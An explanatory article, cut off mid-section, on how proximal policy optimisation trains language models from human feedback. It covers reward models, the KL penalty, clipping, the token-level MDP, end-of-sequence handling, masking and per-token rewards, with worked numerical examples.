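# Token-Level PPO for Language Models Trained from Human Feedback

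## Training from human feedback and PPO in brief

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second model learns from their choices to score any response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the last step when training its 2022 InstructGPT models, and PPO was the usual choice for several years.

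OpenAI researchers designed PPO for simulated robots and video games, where an agent takes a series of actions and can receive a reward after each one. In language model training, each generated token counts as one action, but usually only the finished response gets a score. PPO therefore needs a way to turn that score into a learning signal for every token.

### How a language model generates text

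A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes the prefix, which is the prompt $x$ followed by the text generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. The response ends at a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token or at a length limit.

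Reinforcement learning calls such a rule for choosing actions a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. If $s_t$ is the prefix before token $y_t$, the probability of the whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.18. The response's log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which lets training adjust each token's probability separately.

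### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT recipe. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next token of existing text. In the first stage, contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

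The second stage produces the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers took the model from the first stage, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, and trained it on the comparisons. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the training loss is

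$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0. The scores are a rough guide to what people want, since contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and the reward models predicted the choices of people who had not contributed training data with about 70% accuracy.

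The third stage is reinforcement learning, which needs only prompts (31,000 in this case). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy's weights.

### The objective

A policy that chases the score alone can drift into text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores mean little. The third stage therefore keeps a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage, and charges the policy for moving away from it:

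$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities move further apart. So the objective is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. In some versions of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards predicting pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's results on public language benchmarks.

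The KL penalty slows the drift but doesn't rule it out. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, using a learned reward model and $\beta = 0.05$. Two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, so the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the score. Both runs still ended with higher values of the objective. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

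### The policy gradient

To raise $J$, the optimiser needs its gradient, the direction in weight space along which $J$ rises fastest. The difficulty is that $J$ averages over responses that the policy itself draws at random. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard derivation. Write $R(x, y)$ for the score minus the KL charge. For one prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

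$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The first line uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the second uses the sum of token log-probabilities. $R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the KL penalty, but the extra term averages to zero, by the same argument as for the baseline below. Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable. Sampling responses, weighting every token's direction by $R$, and averaging therefore gives an estimate of the gradient.

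This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$, a number that may depend on the prefix but not on the token that follows it. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because over all possible next tokens $a$

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \big] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

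The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose only two tokens can follow some prefix, "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. The response then ends, with reward 5 after "yes" and 4 after "no". The policy has a single weight, the log-odds of "yes", so the derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". Without a baseline, one sample gives a gradient estimate of either 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 or 4 × (−0.8) = −3.2, and the average is 0.16. With a baseline of 4.8, the mean reward, the two estimates become 0.04 and 0.64. Their average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation drops from 1.68 to 0.24, so training needs 49 times fewer samples to estimate the gradient with the same precision.

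Rewards that arrived before token $t$ drop out for the same reason, since the prefix already fixes them. What remains is the return $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from token $t$ to the end of the response. Three definitions follow:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, y_t = a], \qquad A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V$ is the value of a prefix, and $A$ is the advantage of a token. The advantage is how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. In the example, the value is 4.8, and the advantages are 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". For a real language model, nobody can compute $V$ exactly, so PPO trains a value model, also called a critic, to predict it. PPO then combines these predictions with observed rewards using a formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE).

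### The clipped objective

Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step the policy differs from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that generated the batch. The probability ratio corrects for the difference:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Left to itself, an objective built on $\rho_t A_t$ can lead to destructively large updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising this quantity instead, averaged over all actions:

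$$\min\big( \rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t \big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1 - \varepsilon$ by $1 - \varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1 + \varepsilon$ by $1 + \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 1 or −1, the possibilities look like this:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
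|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | more probable |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | more probable |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | less probable |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | less probable |

Inside the margin, PPO behaves like the plain policy gradient, whatever the sign of the advantage. Outside it, a token stops contributing to the gradient only if its probability has already moved in the direction its advantage favors. A good token at ratio 1.5 is already 50% more likely than it was under the old policy, so the objective is flat and the token adds nothing to the gradient. A good token at ratio 0.5 has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of updates for other tokens, and the gradient still raises its probability. For a bad token, the gradient is zero at ratio 0.5 and still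 lowers the probability at ratio 1.5. Clipping removes the incentive to move further but doesn't strictly limit the ratio, which can still leave the margin because all tokens share the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, with rewards from the simulator and three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of one task, "half cheetah". The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about the right $\varepsilon$ for a language model. Later work on language models, including that of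 Huang and colleagues, still used 0.2.

### One training iteration

PPO in its usual form involves four models.

| Model | Starting point | Trained in the third stage? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | model from the first stage | yes | probabilities for the next token |
| Reference model | model from the first stage | no | probabilities for the KL charge |
| Reward model | model from the first stage, then comparisons | no | one score per response |
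| Value model | reward model | yes | expected return from each prefix |

In Huang and colleagues' setup, the policy begins each iteration by generating 512 responses, and the software stores the probability of every token as $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward model scores each finished response, the reference model computes probabilities for the same tokens, and the value model predicts the return from every prefix. The software uses these numbers to compute the KL penalty and then an advantage for each token.

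PPO then goes over the batch four times. On each pass it adjusts the policy with the clipped objective and the value model to reduce the squared error of its predictions. On the first pass every ratio should equal 1, so clipping has no effect. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would change those ratios. After the fourth pass they discard the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. Their full run of a million responses takes just under 2,000 iterations.

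The value model is itself a language model, so training it takes memory and computation on top of what the policy needs. It can also be fragile. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.

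### From simulated robots to chatbots

PPO appeared in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used it to train language models from human preferences on summarisation and on continuing a text in a given style. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) took the summarisation work further. Ouyang and colleagues closely followed their method to train InstructGPT, but applied it to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers sent. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. After ChatGPT made the approach famous, many open projects also used PPO.

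### PPO in 2026

RLOO and GRPO, the main alternatives to PPO, compare several responses to the same prompt instead of using a value model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) reports that open-source developers largely dropped value models after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. Their stated reasons were that value models take up memory, add complexity and make unreliable predictions.

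Value models have since returned for long tasks. Z.ai trained earlier versions of its open model GLM with GRPO but moved to PPO for GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, it switched because attempts at a task ran so long that the team cut them into pieces, which it could not easily average over. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a relative of PPO, also used to train GLM-5.2, that uses a value model and a single response per prompt. In the paper's tests on a smaller model, this method beat a stabilised GRPO by 97.3% to 93.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and by 29.8% to 27.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

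That lead may depend on how good the value model is at the start of training. *Li²SAO* (2026) reports a reproduction without the extensive value pretraining that Hou and colleagues used. In that reproduction, GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning, while the method with a value model did better on multi-turn tasks. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, fixed several weaknesses of the value model together and matched or beat group-based methods on mathematics and on responses graded against a rubric, though their comparison leaves out the extra resources needed to train the value model.

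In the broadest comparison so far, by Wei and colleagues, whether PPO or GRPO did better depended on batch size. On mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, and GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and above. On terminal tasks for agents, with one training run per setting, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. One PPO variant at batch size 128 matched GRPO at 512 with about a quarter of the computation, but at 2,048 GRPO used 18 to 29% less computation than PPO. Their explanation is that a value model reduces noise, which matters most when samples are few, but its prediction errors remain however large the batch. Their value models also had access to reference solutions or to the grading tests. Training on human preferences seldom has either, so PPO's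 advantage at small batches could well be smaller there.

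## States, actions and the end of an episode in text generation

PPO works on a Markov decision process, a formal description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. One run from start to finish is an episode. When a language model answers a prompt $x$, the episode is one response:

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad y_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, y_t)$$

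The state $s_t$ is the prefix, the action $y_t$ is one token from the vocabulary, and the transition appends that token to the prefix. The first state is the prompt alone. The episode ends when the policy outputs EOS or the response reaches $H$ tokens. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, so a later reward counts as much as an immediate one.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covers states, actions and the end of an episode in one sentence and a footnote. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) defines them in full without fixing the value of $\gamma$. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) still uses that definition, with $\gamma = 1$.

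Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the response "It is Paris" consists of four actions, one for each of the three words and one to stop. The space before a word is part of that word's token, so it is not a separate action.

| $t$ | State $s_t$ | Action $y_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of France? | "It" |
| 2 | What is the capital of France? It | " is" |
| 3 | What is the capital of France? It is | " Paris" |
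| 4 | What is the capital of France? It is Paris | EOS |

### Where the randomness comes from

A process has the Markov property if the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Text generation has this property trivially, because the state is the entire history. Ending the episode at a length limit preserves the property, because the prefix determines how many tokens the response already has.

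A drawback of using the whole prefix as the state is that the states form a tree. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but two different token sequences never lead to the same prefix. Training therefore rarely visits a state twice, except near the prompt, and a value model has to generalise from similar prefixes. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this choice of state, together with the usual way of assigning reward, effectively reduces the process to a contextual bandit, a problem with a single choice per prompt. That objection is strongest against methods that give every token the same credit, but a value model can still assign different values to $s_3$ and $s_4$.

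The transition is deterministic, so once the policy has picked " Paris" in $s_3$, the next state is certain. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, all the randomness lies in the policy. What follows a prefix is still uncertain because the policy has yet to draw the remaining tokens. From $s_3$ it might continue with " Paris", " the" or " called", so $V(s_3)$ is an average over all the responses that could follow.

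A certain transition simplifies the advantage. In general, the value of an action involves an average over the states it might lead to. Here there is only one such state, so with $\gamma = 1$ and $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$,

$$A(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If " Paris" earns no reward of its own, its advantage is simply $V(s_4) - V(s_3)$, the change in value between two neighbouring prefixes.

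Software can also restart an episode from any point by feeding a prefix back into the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses this to estimate values without a value model, by averaging the returns of several continuations sampled from a prefix. Ignoring the KL penalty, suppose an automatic check gives 1 to responses that name Paris and 0 to all others. If six of eight continuations from $s_3$ name Paris, the estimate of $V(s_3)$ is 0.75. Every continuation from $s_4$ scores 1 because $s_4$ already contains " Paris", so the estimated advantage of that token is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The value estimate is correct on average for any number of continuations, but sampling more makes it less noisy and takes more computation.

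### Comparison with an Atari game

Many of the standard tools of deep reinforcement learning come from settings like Atari games, where the field had an early success. Most of the following comparison between such settings and text generation comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025).

| | Atari game | Text generation with human feedback |
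|---|---|---|
| State | image on the screen | prompt and tokens so far |
| Actions | about 10 | tens of thousands or more |
| Next state | the game determines it by rules the agent doesn't know | the old prefix plus the chosen token |
| Rewards | frequent in most games | usually one noisy score per response |
| Restart | usually from the beginning | from any prefix |

The last row depends partly on software. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, only allows a return to the initial state. Unlike a prefix, a single Atari image isn't quite a Markov state, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving.

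The number of actions is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the policy begins as a trained language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible responses of 24 tokens, but the policy gives almost all of them a negligible probability. An Atari agent that starts from random weights has far fewer actions but lacks this prior training. Ramamurthy and colleagues still suspected that the size of the action space was a core cause of unstable training. They built a variant of PPO that samples only from the most probable tokens, and reported that it was more stable than ordinary PPO with automatic metrics as rewards.

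### Why the discount factor is 1

With a discount factor, the return from token $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

If the only reward is a score $r$ at the last token, the return from the first token is $\gamma^{T-1} r$, which equals $r$ at any length when $\gamma = 1$. A discount keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, but a response always ends within $H$ tokens, so it does not need a discount for this purpose. Lambert also argues that because the score applies to the response as a whole, there is no reason to count it less at the beginning than at the end.

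A discount would also change what the policy learns. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a score of 1, the four-action response about Paris has a return of 0.857 from its first token, and a twelve-action response has 0.569. With a score of −1, the returns are −0.857 and −0.569, so the longer response has the higher return. A discount therefore shortens responses with positive scores and lengthens those with negative scores. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, where it happens to lie would determine which responses are shortened.

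Automatic checks that give 1 or 0 avoid this problem, and with them a discount can be used deliberately to save tokens. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this using GRPO and rewards for correct answers. In runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, smaller values of $\gamma$ reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. The main comparisons show discounting at its best, because the researchers reported only the discounted setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy.

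There is some evidence against $\gamma = 1$. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.95$ gave more stable training when a model continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. This result comes from one task, and the reward didn't come from human comparisons. Later work on human preferences mostly kept $\gamma = 1$. Discounting becomes extreme for long responses. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first of 1,000 tokens would receive about 0.004% of the final score.

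For agents that act over several turns, *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) applies a discount between turns but not between the tokens of one turn. Discounting within a turn would make the turn's value depend on how many tokens it contained, and the token-level objective would no longer agree with the turn-level one.

### How an episode ends

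EOS is an action like any other. In $s_4$ the policy could have generated a comma and continued, so the choice to stop has its own advantage and gradient. EOS also receives the reward model's score, as *Back to Basics* (2024) describes.

There are two ways to define the end of an episode. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats a state as terminal once the policy has chosen EOS or reached the maximum length. Sun and van der Schaar instead let the process continue formally, but make any state containing EOS absorbing, so further actions leave it unchanged. The returns are the same as long as an absorbing state gives no reward.

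The length limit is different, because the policy didn't choose to stop. With $H = 3$, the example would break off after " Paris" without an EOS. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, when a time limit interrupts a task that would otherwise continue, algorithms often add the value model's estimate of the missing rewards. The usual definition for text treats the limit as the end of the episode, with no rewards after it, but doesn't settle what score an unfinished response should get. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model only on its output at EOS, so they regard the score of a response without EOS as undefined.

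Huang and colleagues give any response without EOS a fixed score of −1, a rule they call the EOS trick. The idea goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), although the rule there concerned punctuation. When the model continued a story, it generated 24 tokens, and the software cut the text at the first full stop from token 16 onwards. A continuation without a full stop in that range got −1. For summaries, the rule required a line break between tokens 55 and 75. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues later applied the same penalty to a missing EOS, because the summaries from the latter's released model always end with EOS and stay under 48 tokens.

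Giving unfinished responses a score of −1 does not always penalize them. Ziegler and colleagues had scaled their rewards so that the original model's responses averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If those scores were roughly bell-shaped, about one response in six would score below −1. Huang and colleagues print a finished summary, written by a model before reinforcement learning, that scored −3.4, which is lower than an unfinished summary would have scored. The model has an incentive to finish only once finished responses usually score above −1. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the trained models did learn to end their summaries with EOS.

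Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in a widely used open-source library, recommends a different version, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response without EOS. The example commands subtract 1. An unfinished response with a score of −3.4 would then get −4.4 instead of −1, so the penalty never raises the score of an unfinished response. But the reward model must still score unfinished text, which it may not have been trained on. Both versions are separate from penalties that grow as a response becomes too long.

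Some software also generates tokens after the end of a response. In a 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's code from 2019 and found that it always sampled a fixed number of tokens, even if EOS appeared earlier, so that all responses in a batch had the same length. With six tokens, the example might be "It", " is", " Paris", EOS, " The", " city". In their later summarisation project, Huang and colleagues sampled 53 tokens, cut each response at EOS and filled the rest with padding, a placeholder token with no meaning.

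The blog post says that OpenAI's own summarisation code stops at EOS, while the later paper says that it samples 48 tokens and truncates them afterwards. The two procedures are equivalent for training if the loss excludes the tokens after EOS.

### Which tokens count, and where their probabilities are

Training software processes the prompt, response and padding as one sequence, but only the response tokens are actions. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, shows why the rest drops out of the gradient. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of the prompt, the policy's tokens and the transitions, and only those of the policy's tokens depend on the weights $\theta$. In code, a mask excludes the prompt and padding by multiplying their log-probabilities by 0 and those of the response tokens by 1.

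Applying the mask takes some care, because a language model's output at one position is a prediction for the next. Suppose the prompt takes up seven tokens and two padding tokens follow the response:

| Position | Token here | Token predicted here | State | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | "What" to " France" | the rest of the prompt | – | 0 |
| 7 | "?" | "It" | $s_1$ | 1 |
| 8 | "It" | " is" | $s_2$ | 1 |
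| 9 | " is" | " Paris" | $s_3$ | 1 |
| 10 | " Paris" | EOS | $s_4$ | 1 |
| 11 | EOS | padding | – | 0 |
| 12–13 | padding | not used | – | 0 |

The response is at positions 8 to 11, but its probabilities come from the outputs at positions 7 to 10. If a programmer forgets this shift, the code still runs, but it computes the probability that "It" follows "It" rather than the question. The value model needs the same shift. Its prediction for $s_1$ must come from position 7, because the input at position 8 already includes "It". A baseline from position 8 would depend on the action, and subtracting it could bias the gradient.

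Prompt tokens have a mask of 0 in the loss, but the model still needs them as input. Padding should affect neither the loss nor how the model processes the real tokens. A separate attention mask hides padding from the model, and the software must also number the positions so that padding doesn't shift the real tokens. OpenAI's 2019 code handled both the attention mask and the position numbering.

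The EOS token must keep a mask of 1. Many programmers also use EOS as the padding token, which Huang and colleagues advise against. Software that masks padding then masks the real EOS too, so in the first training stage the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing. The same mistake in PPO would remove the action that receives the score.

Tool output also needs a mask of 0. Suppose the policy answers the question about France by writing a search query, gets back a line from an encyclopaedia and then writes "It is Paris". The query and the answer are actions, but the encyclopaedia line is only part of the prefix. Without the mask, a high score would train the policy to write search results itself.

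Tools also make the next state uncertain, since a search may return different results on different days. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) treats tasks with tools as partially observable because the agent's text doesn't fully show the files and programs it works on. For the same reason, a restart from a prefix may fail, since feeding the old tokens back into the model doesn't restore a file that the agent has deleted.

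### Using the probabilities that produced the response

The policy gradient assumes that the tokens were sampled from the same policy whose log-probabilities the software differentiates. Sampling temperature, dropout and changes in tokenisation can each break this assumption.

A model computes a raw number, or logit, $z_a$ for every token $a$. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before they become probabilities:

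$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. Suppose only " Paris" and " the" can follow "It is", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, a common setting, the probabilities become 0.879 and 0.121. If the software samples at 0.7 but computes gradients at 1, the derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of " Paris" is 0.2 for " Paris" and −0.8 for " the". Its average over the sampled tokens is 0.879 × 0.2 − 0.121 × 0.8 = 0.079, when it should be 0. So even if both tokens always received a reward of 1, training without a baseline would keep making " Paris" more probable.

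If the software computes the old and new probabilities at the same wrong temperature, their ratio still starts at 1, so the ratio doesn't reveal the mistake.

Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by building the temperature into the model. They divided the original model's logits by 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the task, then sampled and trained at temperature 1. When Huang and colleagues left out this scaling in an informal test of their reproduction, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The reference model must use the same temperature. Otherwise, the KL penalty compares different distributions even when both models have identical weights.

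Dropout randomly changes the network on each pass, so the same token after the same prefix gets different probabilities during generation and training. If " Paris" had a probability of 0.8 during generation and 0.6 during the first training pass, its ratio would be 0.75 before any weight had changed, which is outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The per-token KL penalty would be just as unreliable. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policy without dropout, and Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training with dropout often diverged.

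Converting a response to text and back can change its tokens. The policy might write " Paris" as two tokens, " Par" and "is". The text would be the same, but the episode would have five actions instead of four and would pass through different states. If the training software then converts the text back with " Paris" as one token, it computes the probability of an action that the policy never took. Storing the original token numbers prevents this for a single response.

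Agents make it harder to preserve the tokens the model generated, because the program around the model often exchanges text with it and resends the whole conversation at each step. He and colleagues give the example of "having", which a model generated as "h" and "aving" and which came back as "hav" and "ing". They also found that mismatches can arise when the template that formats a conversation adds or removes markers while reprocessing the history, or when software that handles tool calls repairs faulty output before passing it on.

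One remedy is to train on every call to the model separately. This keeps the tokens exact but repeats a lot of computation on shared prefixes. Some frameworks put the original tokens back into the later prompt, which saves computation but changes the prompt that the next response followed. He et al. join two calls only if their tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sample. When they trained a coding agent, only 36% of episodes remained a single sample, and the average was 2.4 samples per episode. Retokenisation caused only some of the splits, since their agent software can also summarise its history or hand work to other agents.

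## Turning one score for a response into a reward at each token

Once a response is finished, the training software has its tokens, their probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and one score from the reward model. The standard rule charges every token for its own departure from the reference model and adds the score at the last token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

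Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, give this as the reward in existing open-source PPO software. With a discount factor of 1, the return from the first token is the plain sum of these rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = r(x, y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

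The last step holds because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the response-level objective $J(\theta)$, so a policy that maximises the token rewards also maximises $J(\theta)$.

Suppose "It is Paris" gets a score of 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-ratio in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference model's. A value of 0.5 for " Paris" means the policy gives that token 1.65 times the probability the reference model does.

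| Token | Log-ratio | KL term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.2 | −0.02 | | −0.02 |
| " is" | −0.1 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| " Paris" | 0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
| EOS | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 0.6 | −0.06 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The token " is" gets a small positive reward because the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does. The log-ratio for a whole response can also be negative, but its true average over the policy's own responses can't be, because that average is a KL divergence, which is never negative. If the average in a training log is clearly below zero over many responses, the software has probably computed probabilities for a different policy from the one that sampled the tokens.

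The sign of the KL term is easy to get wrong. In their 2023 blog post, Huang and colleagues explain that the term should discourage the policy from moving far from the original model, but their worked example adds $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the score. Implemented as written, the example would make the rewards above 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 and 1.0, which sum to 1.06, and training would reward the policy for drifting away from the original model. The objective requires a minus sign, which appears in both the later paper by Huang and colleagues and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

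### Reading the score at EOS

A reward model outputs a number at every position of the text, but the software keeps only one. Huang and colleagues report that, for one summary, a one-billion-parameter reward model output −4.87, −4.47 and −5.85 at the first three tokens, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at EOS. Outputs before EOS were almost always negative across the policies and reward models they examined.

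These early numbers have no defined meaning, because the loss on human comparisons uses only the output at EOS. If a programmer used them as token rewards, most tokens in this summary would lower the policy's total reward by four to seven points, and the policy could raise its total by stopping sooner. In a model that reads from left to right, the output at EOS is also the only one computed from the complete response.

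The reward model could instead learn to give its score at a different token. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that OpenAI's newer systems use a dedicated reward token. PPO must read the score at whichever token the reward model learned to use. In the printed example, reading one position too early would give 0.24 instead of 0.65.

### The zero point and scale of the scores

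Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so researchers choose the zero point. After training the reward model, Huang and colleagues compute its mean score on the human-written summaries and adjust its last layer to make that mean 0.

Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the constant acts as a baseline. The constant still matters when scores are used alongside a fixed number, such as the −1 for a missing EOS. Subtracting a constant can also give the value model a better starting point. According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 code initializes the weights of the value model's output layer to zero, so the model first predicts 0 everywhere. If the original model's responses have an average score of 0, that prediction is correct on average.

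Rescaling the scores, as Ziegler and colleagues did, changes the objective. Dividing them by 2 has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$. In their summarisation project, Huang and colleagues centred the scores without rescaling them. The standard deviation of the scores on validation data was 1.36 with the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 with the 6.9-billion one. The same $\beta$ of 0.05 therefore imposed a penalty about 40% stronger, relative to the spread of scores, with the 2.8-billion model.

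### Fixed and adaptive β

A fixed $\beta$ keeps the objective the same throughout training but leaves open how far the policy will drift. Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target for the KL divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch. Lambert gives the rule:

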